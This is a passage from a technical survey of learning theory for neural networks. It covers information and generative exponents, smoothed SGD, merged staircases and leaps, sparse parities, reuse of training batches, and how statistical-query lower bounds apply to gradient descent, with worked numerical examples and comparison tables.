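These results assume that the activation matches the target. If it does not, the degree-j part of the signal is proportional to the product of the activation's and the target's degree-j coefficients. A linear neuron trained on z² − 1 gets no signal, so its weight vector wanders over the sphere. If the coefficients agree in sign at degree 2 and disagree at degree 4, with products of equal size, the neuron turns towards v but stops at an overlap of 1/√2. With an odd information exponent, a single neuron must also start with a positive overlap, because a negative overlap shrinks to zero and the neuron gets stuck there. A network with many neurons avoids this problem because about half of them start with a positive overlap.

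Training the hidden weights reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of n compared with a frozen layer. It reduces computation much less, because each example takes about n operations, which brings the total to about n^k, the same order as N(n,k).

A sample size of n^(k−1) on the sphere is consistent with the previous section's lower bound, because that bound assumed the least helpful errors possible. Under that assumption, a polynomial number of correlational queries was useless until each answer was as accurate as an average over about N(n,k) examples. With n = 100, k = 3 and 10,000 examples, each coordinate of the gradient has a true value of about 0.001 and a sampling error of about 0.01. An adversarial oracle could hide the signal by answering zero for every coordinate. Random sampling errors, however, are unrelated to v, while the 100 small true values all line up with it.

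### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, compared online SGD with what correlational queries allow. For a single-index target with information exponent k, any algorithm that makes q correlational queries needs a tolerance of at most about

(log(qn)/n)^(k/4)

to reach an error below 1/2. A tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples, so the bound is about n^(k/2) examples unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries. Online SGD reaches this for k = 2, but the gap widens with k. For k = 6 the two numbers are n⁵ and n³.

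Damian and colleagues closed the gap by smoothing the loss. They replace the loss at each weight vector u with its average over all unit vectors at angle arctan λ from u, then run online SGD on the smoothed loss. For k ≥ 3 and λ between 1 and n^(1/4), the search takes about n^(k−1)/λ^(2k−4) examples. At λ = n^(1/4) this is n^(k/2), which matches the correlational bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm then turns off the smoothing and needs about n/ε more examples to reach an error of ε.

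For k = 3, the original loss depends on the overlap through a³, which is almost flat near zero. Averaging over the surrounding directions changes a³ to roughly (a³ + 3aλ²/n)/λ³, which has a linear term. With n = 100, λ = n^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 and a = 0.1, the push towards v falls to about a third, but the noise in a single example's gradient falls to about a thirtieth. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about ten times larger, and its square about a hundred times larger.

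Joshi and colleagues explain this with spherical harmonics. At a fixed input length r, the target (v·x)³ − 3(v·x) has both a cubic part and a linear part. The linear part is 3(r²/(n+2) − 1)(v·x), whose coefficient is positive for long inputs and negative for short ones, so it cancels on average. For n = 100, the linear part makes up about 3 percent of the target's average square. But it is spread over only 100 harmonics, while the cubic part is spread over 171,600, so the linear part is about 50 times as strong per harmonic. Plain SGD follows the cubic part and hardly uses the input's length. Smoothing multiplies each degree-j harmonic by P_j(1/√(1+λ²)). With n = 100 and λ = 3.2, it keeps 30 percent of degree 1 and 2 percent of degree 3. In general, it shifts the weight to degree 1 when k is odd and to degree 2 when k is even.

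This explanation, which Joshi and colleagues present as an informal calculation, also implies that the method stops working when all inputs have the same length, as in Vempala and Wilmes's setting. The linear part is then zero, and smoothed SGD again needs n^(k−1) examples. An algorithm can still succeed with n^(k/2) examples on the sphere by estimating a table of n^k correlations and extracting v from it, but the known method takes about n^(k+1) operations. A gradient method thus matches the n^(k/2) correlational bound, up to logarithms, for single-index targets with Gaussian inputs, assuming the learner knows the curve σ.

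In experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5 and n from 256 to 8,192, Damian and colleagues counted the examples their algorithm needed to raise the squared overlap to 0.5. The count grew like a power of n, with an exponent close to k/2 in all three cases.

The following table compares sample sizes for k = 3, ignoring constants and logarithms in the last three rows.

| Method or limit | Samples | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
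|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hidden layer | N(n,k) | 171,600 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Online SGD | n^(k−1) | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| Correlational bound, reached by smoothed SGD | n^(k/2) | 1,000 | 10⁶ |
| Information limit | n | 100 | 10,000 |

The information limit applies when the labels are noisy and the hidden direction can be any unit vector. Identifying the direction from a finite list, as in the previous section, can take far fewer examples. Because the polynomial z³ − 3z has generative exponent 1, algorithms that apply a nonlinear function to the label can learn it with fewer examples than the correlational bound requires.

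### Staircases and leaps

A target that depends on several unknown coordinates can be much easier or much harder than its degree suggests. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of n random ±1 inputs:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both functions have degree 3 and depend on three coordinates. Any method that fits a linear combination of fixed features needs on the order of n³ samples to learn either one. A network that trains its hidden layer needs only on the order of n samples to learn the second function, but more than that for the first.

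A neuron's weights start out small. Each term of the target contributes to the gradient for the weight of each coordinate in the term, and the size of that contribution is roughly the product of the neuron's weights for the term's other coordinates. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient for the first weight is proportional to w₂w₃. With the weight vector scaled to length 1, each weight starts at about 1/√n, so the gradient starts at about 1/n, as for a single-index target with k = 3.

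In the second target, the term x₁ gives w₁ a constant gradient from the start of training. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, and once both weights are large, x₁x₂x₃ moves w₃. Learning each low-degree term therefore identifies a coordinate that the network can combine with the next one.

The merged-staircase property makes this precise. A target has it if its terms can be put in an order in which each term contains at most one coordinate that no earlier term contains. Some examples show that the property does not depend on degree:

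| Target | Merged staircase? | Largest number of new coordinates in one step |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | yes | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | yes | 1 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | 2 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | no | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | no | 3 |

Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning with order n samples. Their networks have one very wide hidden layer, are scaled so that the weights move far from their starting values, and are trained on each example only once. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the target's coefficients. The exceptions are certain symmetric targets, for which the training dynamics degenerate. If the number of relevant coordinates grows slowly with n, such a network still learns staircases with polynomially many samples, while every linear method needs superpolynomially many.

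The last column of the table is the target's leap, the size of the largest jump when the terms are taken in the best order. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD takes a time of about

n^max(leap, 2)

to learn a target with a fixed number of relevant coordinates, up to logarithms. They proved a version of this for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and one-hidden-layer networks, with some technical restrictions on how SGD runs. Training in these cases goes from one plateau to the next, and the network picks up new coordinates between plateaus.

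Processing one example takes about n operations, so a leap of 2 or more corresponds to about n^(leap−1) samples. For x₁x₂x₃ this gives n², or 10,000 when n = 100, compared with about 100 for the staircase. The sample counts for leaps of 1 and 2 differ only by a logarithmic factor, as they did for information exponents 1 and 2. The conjecture therefore gives the same estimate for both, although x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which has leap 2, cannot be learned with a fixed multiple of n samples.

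Adding low-degree terms to a target can thus make its high-degree part easier to learn. This never happens with a frozen hidden layer, where the degrees evolve independently. In a staircase, the network still learns lower-degree terms earlier, but a term of degree 10 may be no harder to learn than one of degree 2 if the network has already learned nine of its coordinates from earlier terms.

Smoothing does not remove the slowdown caused by a large leap. With Gaussian inputs, x₁x₂x₃ is purely degree 3 on inputs of any fixed norm, so it has no linear part to amplify. Joshi and colleagues give products of separate coordinates as the case where smoothing fails and the slower table of correlations is needed.

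### Sparse parities

A parity of k unknown coordinates is the hardest case for this mechanism because its leap is k. By the lower bound from the previous section, learning it takes about n^k statistical queries of constant tolerance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit.

They trained fifteen network configurations, from single neurons with an oscillating activation to hidden layers of 1,000 ReLUs, with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination of settings, the networks solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more learning rates. The number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, although the exponent was larger for larger n.

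In most runs the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Three findings suggest that SGD was not searching at random until it hit the right coordinates. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some random searches would. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and little on which examples the network saw. The largest change in any weight also grew steadily during the plateau, which Barak and colleagues call hidden progress.

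An idealised network in their paper shows how progress can stay hidden. The network multiplies k linear functions, each of which reads a separate block of inputs containing one relevant coordinate. All weights start at 1. With unlimited data, only the relevant weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to its (k−1)th power. For k = 3 and blocks of 100 inputs, a relevant weight reaches 2 after half of the training time and 10 after 90 percent of it. The other 99 weights in the block have a Euclidean norm of about 10, so they outweigh the relevant one until then. The sign of the network's output is correct about 50.2 percent of the time at the halfway point and about 66 percent at the 90 percent mark.

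For standard networks, the initial gradient reveals the relevant coordinates if the batch is large enough. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1. The slope for weight i is the average over all inputs of the parity times xᵢ, with inputs that leave the neuron inactive counted as zero. If i belongs to the hidden set, multiplying by xᵢ cancels that coordinate and leaves a parity of degree k−1; otherwise it produces a parity of degree k+1. Whether the neuron is active correlates more strongly with lower-degree parities, so the relevant weights have larger slopes. For n = 101 and k = 2, the slopes are about 0.04 for the two relevant weights and 0.0004 for the rest. Low-degree bias therefore helps the network find a high-degree target in this case. The gap between the slopes is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so order n^(k−1) samples, up to a logarithm, are enough to detect it.

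Barak and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for complete training. For even k, it requires a hidden layer of about 2^k neurons, batches of about n^k examples and about n steps, for a total of about n^(k+1) examples.

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1) with sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Their version also skips any weight whose gradient is below a threshold in magnitude, and shrinks the hidden weights slightly at each step (weight decay). The activation is z^k, the hidden weights start at ±1, and the output weights are fixed at ±1.

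| Up to logarithms and factors that depend on k and the error | Barak and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 2^Θ(k) | 2^Θ(k) |
| Total samples | n^(k+1) | n^(k−1) |
| Steps | n | log n |

The algorithm works by shrinking unhelpful weights toward zero. With unlimited data, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, so weight decay shrinks them exponentially. The gradient for a relevant weight is proportional to the product of the neuron's other k−1 relevant weights. In about half of the neurons, the output weight equals the product of the signs of the relevant weights. There the gradient step exactly balances the decay, and the relevant weights stay at ±1. In the other half, the relevant weights shrink even faster than the irrelevant ones. After about k log n steps, all weights are close to zero except the relevant ones in the first half.

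What remains is a sum of k-th powers, one for each pattern of signs. For k = 2 it is

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂,

and in general it is the parity multiplied by k!·2^k. The batch has to be large enough for the thresholded signs to agree with those from unlimited data. The slope for a relevant weight is smaller than the size of a single example's contribution by a factor of about n^((k−1)/2), which leads to batches of about n^(k−1).

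Kou and colleagues count each example's effect on each hidden weight as one query. Their algorithm then makes 2^Θ(k)·n^k queries, up to logarithms, and the lower bound is of order n^k. The two also match if one query is an average over a batch. A batch of n^(k−1) examples gives a tolerance τ of about n^(−(k−1)/2), so the bound of C(n,k)·τ² queries from the previous section is of order n, and the algorithm makes about 2^Θ(k)·n·log n. For fixed k, gradient-based training of a small network is therefore optimal for sparse parities among statistical-query algorithms, up to logarithms.

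The theorem's exponents make it look more practical than it is. The batch size includes logarithmic factors with a total power of k + 1, which outweigh the n² saving when n = 100 and k = 3. Using the activation z^k requires knowing k. Sign SGD also depends on the coordinate axes, and Kou and colleagues note that it may work less well if the relevant directions are not aligned with them.

More computation can also reduce the number of samples needed. Kou and colleagues cite an earlier method that learns parities from order n examples, but the numbers of neurons and steps it needs grow exponentially with n.

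For k = 2, ordinary SGD is enough. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, trained both layers of a ReLU network at once on Gaussian inputs labeled by the sign of −x₁x₂. They proved that about n examples, times a power of log n, are enough, which is consistent with a leap of 2. Their bound on the final loss, of order 1/√(log log n), shrinks too slowly to guarantee much at any realistic n, but they also showed that the network correctly classifies nearly all inputs away from the boundary.

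### Learning in stages with both layers

Most of these proofs fix the output weights, train the layers separately, or use a neuron that already has the right activation. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, remove all three simplifications for a single-index target whose curve is unknown. They study an infinitely wide network with unlimited data, in the limit of large n. Both layers train together, but the output weights learn 1/ε times faster, where ε is small. The target and the activation have positive coefficients in every degree.

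The network learns the constant part of the target in time about ε log(1/ε), and the linear part in about √ε log(1/ε). Gerbelot and Mourrat proved both rates, which Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted with a non-rigorous calculation. The quadratic part takes time of order at least ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, these times are about 0.0009, 0.09 and at least 0.1. The last two are close because of the logarithm, and they separate clearly only for much smaller ε.

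The network again learns the components in order of degree, but they no longer evolve separately. In a simplified system that leaves out the parts above degree 2, Gerbelot and Mourrat found that the constant and linear parts continue to affect training after the network has learned them. A small fraction of the neurons grows strongly to fit the quadratic part, while the others adjust in a way that preserves what the network has already learned. The earlier prediction for the quadratic part neglected this influence.

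## Queries that transform the label, and data used twice

No efficient correlational algorithm can learn the target z³ − 3z from fewer than about n^1.5 samples. A learner that first applies a nonlinear function to the label needs only about n samples. Gradient descent on the squared loss can apply such a function if it uses each example twice.

### A label that correlates with no linear function

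Let z = v·x, where the inputs are standard Gaussian and v is the unknown direction, and let y = z³ − 3z. The average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0, because z⁴ has average 3 and z² has average 1. Any linear function of x in a direction orthogonal to v is independent of y, so its correlation with y is also zero. The average of y·x over many examples is therefore zero apart from sampling noise.

The average of y·z is zero because the contributions from two groups of inputs cancel. The label y lies between −2 and 2 exactly when z does, and outside that range the two have the same sign. The inputs with |z| > 2, about 4.6 percent of the total, contribute +0.864 to the average, and the other 95.4 percent contribute −0.864.

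A learner can break the cancellation by ignoring the small labels. Let T(y) be 1 when y > 2, −1 when y < −2, and 0 otherwise. The average of T(y)·x is then 0.108·v, where v is the hidden direction. With M examples, the sampling error in this average has length √(0.0455·n/M), which equals the signal's length of 0.108 when M is about 3.9n. At that point the estimate has an overlap of about 0.7 with v. For n = 10,000 this takes 39,000 examples, compared with roughly a million at the n^1.5 rate.

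### The generative exponent

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) works out how much any transformation of the label can help. Let h_j be the degree-j Hermite polynomial with average square 1, and let ζ_j(y) be the average of h_j(z) over all inputs whose label is y. The generative exponent s is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which ζ_j is not identically zero.

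The average of T(y)·h_j(z) equals the average of T(y)·ζ_j(y). Some transformation T therefore gives the label a degree-j component exactly when ζ_j is not zero everywhere, and T = ζ_j is one such transformation. The generative exponent s is thus the lowest information exponent that any transformation can produce. Leaving the label unchanged counts as a transformation, so s is at most the information exponent k.

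For polynomials, s is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the polynomial is even. A polynomial's label is very large only when |z| is large, so a learner that keeps only the very large labels always finds a correlation with z² − 1. If the polynomial is even, every function of its label is also even in z, so s cannot be 1.

The function z² exp(−z²) has s = 4. Each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probability of each value is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. For example, z² = 0.5 and z² = 1.756 both give the label 0.303, with probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40, so the average of z² is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1.756 ≈ 1. This average is 1 for every label, so no function of the label correlates with z² − 1, the degree-2 term. The degree-1 and degree-3 correlations are also zero because the function is even. The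 degree-4 correlation can be nonzero because z⁴ is near 1 when the label is close to its maximum, while the overall average of z⁴ is 3.

| Target | k | s | Correlational bound on samples | SQ bound on samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | n | n |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | n^1.5 | n |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | n² | n |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | n² | n² |
| z times independent Gaussian noise | none | 2 | cannot learn it | n |

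In the last row, the average label is zero for every input, so correlational queries return nothing, but the average of y² is z².

The last column comes from a lower bound for all statistical queries. For correlational queries, the difficulty depended on the correlation between two targets with different hidden directions u and v. This correlation is a sum of powers (u·v)^j, each weighted by the squared size of the target's degree-j component. Damian and colleagues proved that the same sum applies to general queries if each weight is replaced by the average of ζ_j(y)², which measures the signal strength in degree j. The sum then starts at j = s, and its first term is of order n^(−s/2) because u·v is about 1/√n for random directions. A polynomial number of queries is therefore not enough unless each answer is about as accurate as an average over n^(s/2) examples.

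An algorithm matches this bound using about n^(s/2) samples, or n if that is larger. It replaces each label y by ζ_s(y), compresses the degree-s correlations into a matrix when s is even or a vector when s is odd, and refines the resulting estimate of v. The bound does not cover methods outside the statistical-query model. When labels have no noise, lattice algorithms such as LLL can beat it on certain periodic targets, much as Gaussian elimination beats the bound for parities.

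### Why a Lipschitz query still faces n^Ω(k)

These results seem to conflict with part 2 of the lower bound by Vempala and Wilmes. Their hidden degree-3 polynomial f_u is almost exactly (z³ − 3z)/√6, and part 2 lets a query apply any λ-Lipschitz function to the label, yet still requires an accuracy of n^Ω(k)/λ. Neither paper compares the two results. The explanation below is an inference from their definitions and is based on the scale of the labels.

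With n = 10,000 and k = 3 again, a typical label has size 1 and the largest possible one is about 408,000. Dividing by √6 changes the threshold from 2 to about 0.82. A continuous version of T can rise from 0 to 1 with slope 1 as the label goes from 0.82 to 1.82, and do the opposite for negative labels.

The queries in the theorem take the label divided by 408,000 as input, so the same rise from 0 to 1 must happen over an interval of length 1/408,000. The slope is then 408,000, and the theorem's class of queries contains this function only if λ is at least 408,000.

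As shown in the section on statistical queries, the oracle can answer as though all labels were zero until t exceeds about 408,000/λ. At λ = 408,000 this threshold is t = 1, so the oracle loses that ability at the same slope where the useful query becomes available. For general k that slope is √N(n,k), or about n^(k/2).

The proof supports this reading. Vempala and Wilmes take functions that pick out the labels near a chosen value, apply them to two targets f_u and f_v, and bound the covariance of the results. Their lemma bounds this covariance, relative to the product of the two averages, by order (u·v)² log n. The bound is valid for even k. For odd k, a large positive label implies a large positive z, which leaves a term proportional to u·v that the inequality in their proof omits. The power of u·v does not grow with k in either case, so the lemma cannot be the source of n^Ω(k). That comes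 from a later step, which allows the covariance to be larger by a factor of N(n,k), the square of the largest label. This factor is large enough that the theorem holds despite the error in the lemma.

A learner working from data also would not divide by the largest possible label, 408,000, which occurs only at x = u. Among a million random inputs, the largest |z| is about 5 and the largest label is about 40, so a learner that divided by the largest label in its sample would need a λ of only about 40.

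The two results are therefore consistent, because Vempala and Wilmes bound learners that read labels too coarsely to distinguish typical values, while Damian and colleagues bound learners that can distinguish them. For polynomials with one hidden direction, the complexity of learning with these finer label readings does not grow with the degree, apart from constants. Neither result changes the correlational bound.

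### Two gradient steps on the same example

With the squared loss and fresh data at every step, the gradient contains the label only as a multiplier. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that this changes as soon as training uses the same batch twice. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the reason with one neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on a single example (x, y). Only the part of the gradient that contains the label matters here. With learning rate η, the first step gives

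w₁ = η σ′(0) y x.

The second step adds η y σ′(w₁·x) x. But w₁·x equals c·y, where c = η σ′(0) ‖x‖², so the label now sits inside σ′. Expanding σ′ as a power series gives

w₂ = η [2σ′(0) y + σ″(0) c y² + ½ σ‴(0) c² y³ + …] x.

The squared length ‖x‖² is close to n, so a learning rate of order 1/n makes c a constant, and all the powers of y matter. For y = z³ − 3z, the averages of y·x and y²·x are both zero, but the average of y³·x is 324·v, so the cubed label reveals the direction v in two steps.

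If the second step used a fresh example (x′, y′) instead, w₁·x′ would contain x·x′, which is only about √n, and would not involve y′. The gradient would then contain y′ only to the first power.

Reusing data is not enough on its own to produce powers of the label. The algorithm of Vempala and Wilmes also uses one sample for all its steps, but its hidden layer is frozen and each step changes the output weights by a linear function of the labels, so doubling every label doubles the trained network's output. Powers of the label appear only when training changes the hidden weights, because only then does the label pass through the nonlinear activation.

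With a whole batch of order n examples, w₁·x_i also contains contributions from all the other examples, which add noise about as large as the useful part. Dandi and colleagues proved that the mechanism still works despite this noise. Under some conditions on the activation, two steps on the same batch give the hidden weights a clear overlap with every direction that correlates linearly with some polynomial in the label. If the target is an even function of z, no finite number of such steps is enough in the limit of large n.

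They also ran the experiment with n = 5,000, batches of 15,000 examples and a single ReLU neuron, which their theorem does not cover. On z³ − 3z, the neuron had a visible overlap with v after two steps on the same batch, but learned nothing with fresh batches. On z⁴ − 6z² + 3, it failed with both reused and fresh batches. The positive result refuted a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could at best bring gradient descent on the squared loss down to the correlational rate of n^(k/2).

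An overlap with v isn't enough to learn the target, and targets that are even functions need more steps. Lee and colleagues handled both problems. They train the hidden layer with reused batches, then the output weights, and give each neuron its own random polynomial activation so that the power of y that the target requires appears in some of them. For any polynomial in one hidden direction, this method reaches a small test error with about n samples and n steps, up to logarithms, and a number of neurons polylogarithmic in n. For a general target, it needs about n^(s−1) samples when s is 2 or more.

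Their experiment used a more ordinary network of 1,024 ReLU neurons, again with z³ − 3z as the target. Gradient descent ran for 16,384 steps on one fixed batch and reached a low test error when the number of examples was roughly proportional to n. Online SGD with batches of eight failed to find the direction even with on the order of n² examples.

A learner can benefit from using data twice without storing it. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies training that handles one example at a time and then discards it. For each example, the algorithm takes a trial step, computes the gradient again at the trial point, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. Two existing optimisers do this: the extragradient method, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes the trial step uphill. The overlap with v becomes noticeable after order n log² n samples for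 every polynomial target. Real data sets also contain near-duplicates, so even one pass through them involves some reuse.

### Gradient training at the statistical-query limit

The rate of n^(s−1) leaves a gap for s ≥ 3, since the lower bound is n^(s/2). Chen and colleagues closed this gap for every s, up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm changes ordinary training in two ways. First, it replaces the squared loss with another function ℓ of the difference between label and output. If the output weights are small, the gradient then contains ℓ′(y) where the squared loss would give a multiple of y, so choosing the loss also chooses the label transformation. Second, it computes each neuron's gradient at many randomly perturbed copies of its weights and averages the results, which is related to smoothing the loss.

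When s = 4 and n = 10,000, the signal along v for a neuron that starts in a random direction is about n^(−3/2) = 10⁻⁶, while the noise from a single example in that direction is of order 1. Detecting the signal without averaging takes n³ = 10¹² examples. Averaging over perturbed copies weakens the signal by a factor of n^(1/4) = 10, because each copy keeps only a small part of the original direction. It reduces the noise by a factor of n^(3/4) = 1,000, because the copies point in nearly perpendicular directions and most of their noise cancels. The signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of 100, so the number of examples needed falls by a factor of 100², to 10⁸ = n².

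Chen and colleagues tested this on z² exp(−z²). They trained networks for many combinations of dimension and sample size and measured how well the eight best-aligned neurons matched the hidden direction. On logarithmic axes, the lines of equal alignment had slopes close to 2, consistent with the n² rate.

The algorithm in the theorem counts as gradient-based training only in a loose sense. The learner has to know s, because the activation must have no components below degree s, and the general construction uses a specially designed random loss. The number of perturbed copies grows like n^((s+1)/2), which is 10¹⁰ in the example above. The algorithm computes about n^(s+1/2) gradients, each for one example and one copy of a neuron, whereas the matrix method of Damian and colleagues takes about n^(s/2+1) elementary operations. Gradient training therefore matches the best known sample size but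 not the best known running time.

Reusing a batch is a special case of this framework that is enough for polynomials. For s ≥ 3 it may need more than about n^(s/2) samples, because two steps on the same batch produce low-degree components that add noise without adding signal. If v has only q nonzero coordinates, with q much smaller than √n, a modified perturbation reduces the sample size to about q^s, and Chen and colleagues proved a statistical-query lower bound of the same order.

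### Samples and time, degree by degree

In the theory of Vempala and Wilmes, each degree k has its own complexity, determined by N(n,k). Joshi and colleagues recovered this form for learners that may transform the label, with inputs from any distribution unchanged by rotation. They define the signal strength S_j in degree j much as above, but they use the Gegenbauer polynomial instead of the Hermite polynomial and average over inputs with the same label and length.

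For a learner that uses only degree-j harmonics, with j ≥ 2, the lower bounds up to constants are

samples: n^(j/2) / S_j,  time: n^j / S_j.

For j = 1, the bounds are max(√n/S₁, n) samples and max(n^1.5/S₁, n²) time. The bounds for the whole problem are the smallest over all degrees. The n^j in the time bound is again the number of independent harmonics N(n,j), up to a constant.

For each degree j, there are algorithms that match the bounds. For j = 1 and 2, a simple spectral method attains both bounds, up to a logarithm in the time. For j ≥ 3, online SGD attains the time bound but uses n^(j−1)/S_j samples. Estimating a table of n^j correlations attains the sample bound and is guaranteed in general to take time n^(j+1)/S_j, up to a logarithm. For even j, this method can also attain the time bound.

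The best degree for saving samples can differ from the best degree for saving time. Suppose a target has S₄ of order 1 and S₂ = n^(−1.5), with nothing in degrees 1 and 3:

| Degree used | Samples | Time | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^2.5 | n^3.5 | 100,000 samples, 10⁷ operations |
| 4 | n² | n⁴ | 10,000 samples, 10⁸ operations |

Using degree 4 takes less data, while using degree 2 takes less computation. The bounds suggest that no algorithm can match degree 4 on data and degree 2 on computation at once. With Gaussian inputs, the same degree is always best for both.

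For Gaussian inputs with s ≥ 2, the most efficient degree to use is only 1 if s is odd and 2 if s is even, however large s is. The signal at these low degrees comes from small variations in the length of x, which smoothing also exploits. For s = 4, S₂ is of order 1/n, so the formulas give n² samples and n³ time, matching the general rates of n^(s/2) and n^(s/2+1).

Scaling every input to length 1 before training removes this route. The length says nothing about v by itself, and for large n it is almost constant, so the scaling looks harmless. But a learner without the lengths has to work in degree s, and its time rises to n^s:

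| For s = 3 | Samples | Time | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths kept, spectral method | n^1.5 | n^2.5 | 1,000 samples, 10⁵ operations |
| Lengths removed, online SGD | n² | n³ | 10,000 samples, 10⁶ operations |
| Lengths removed, table of correlations | n^1.5 | n⁴ | 1,000 samples, 10⁸ operations |

Online SGD hardly uses the lengths of the inputs, so it needs time n^s even on Gaussian inputs. For s = 2 the two time rates are equal, so scaling the inputs does not slow learning when the target is a polynomial and the learner transforms the label.

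### Several hidden directions

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) extends these bounds to labels that depend on a fixed number of hidden directions. The samples or time needed to first learn something about these directions have the same form as before, n^(j/2) or n^j divided by the signal strength in degree j. The learner can then use what it has found to look for the rest, as in a staircase, and the hardest stage determines the total. The best order of stages can depend on whether the goal is to save samples or time, so the paper defines a version of the leap for each.

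One example is y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z_i is the sign of the input's projection on a different hidden direction. Fitting the cubic term directly takes about n^1.5 samples. A learner can instead find z₁ from the linear term and multiply the label by it, which gives 1 + z₂z₃. It then needs only about n samples to find the other two directions. In this case, the label transformation y² = 2 + 2z₂z₃ also isolates z₂z₃, without finding z₁ first.

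Label transformations don't help with parities, because correlational queries are already as powerful as any other statistical queries when every label is 1 or −1. Arnaboldi and colleagues accordingly list sparse parities among the exceptions to their fast rates. The label y = z₁z₂z₃, a product of three Gaussian coordinates, looks similar but is much easier to learn. Its square grows with the magnitude of each factor, so y² correlates with z₁² − 1, and the lowest useful degree drops from 3 to 2.

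### Fine-tuned targets and noisy labels

According to Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*), parities are the main natural example of a generative exponent above 2. Most other examples depend on exact cancellations. For instance, changing z² exp(−z²) to z² exp(−1.1z²) lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. The largest label then occurs at z² ≈ 0.91 instead of 1, so z² averages less than 1 among inputs with labels near the maximum, which creates a degree-2 signal. This signal is weak, so the change reduces the number of samples needed only when n is large enough.

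Noise in the labels is a more common source of difficulty. Defilippis and colleagues study y = √ρ·σ(z) + noise, where σ is an even function, the noise is standard Gaussian, and ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Their noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest power for which σ(z)^β has a nonzero degree-2 component. When ρ is small, finding the hidden direction takes on the order of n/ρ samples in principle, but approximate message passing, the best of the first-order iterative algorithms, needs on the order of n/ρ^β samples.

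The function z² − 1 has β = 1, so there is no gap. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2 because the function has no degree-2 component but its square does. With ρ = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the two sample sizes are 100n and 10,000n. The exponent is at most 2 for every polynomial of degree below 20. Roughly, the learner needs to detect σ(z)^β, whose effect on the label distribution has size only ρ^(β/2), and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that size.

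Noise also limits when transforming the label is worthwhile. For z⁴ − 6z² + 3, correlational methods work with the untransformed label and need about n²/ρ samples. If learning with the transformed label still takes about n/ρ² samples when ρ shrinks as n grows, which the theorem does not cover, the transformation helps only while ρ is above about 1/n. In the noisy one-bit model of Vempala and Wilmes, ρ is λ²/N(n,k). With λ = 1 and k = 4, that is of order n^(−4), far below this threshold.

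## Is the noise of gradient descent the noise of a statistical query?

Statistical-query lower bounds limit gradient descent only if gradient descent gets no more out of its data than a statistical-query algorithm would. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. Every entry of the gradient is an average over the data.
2. Training estimates this average from a finite batch, which leaves a sampling error of about 1/√b for a batch of b examples.
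3. The sampling error is no more useful to the learner than the worst-case error of the oracle.

The first two premises are safe, but the claim about worst-case error can fail in two ways. Sampling error depends on individual examples, so it can carry information that the true average lacks. It is also random, so it does not systematically cancel a weak signal, as worst-case error can.

### Noise that makes the argument work

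Zhao describes a kind of training to which the lower bounds do apply. Each step follows the exact average gradient and then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight.

Compare a step that uses the exact gradient with one that uses query answers accurate to within τ for each weight. If there are p weights, the two results differ by at most about √p·τ before the noise. Adding the noise turns them into two Gaussian clouds that overlap almost completely if √p·τ is much smaller than s. The two runs can then share their random draws so that they land on exactly the same weights, except with a probability of about √p·τ/s. Over T steps, correlational queries therefore reproduce the entire run with probability 1 − δ if their tolerance is about

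δs/(T√p).

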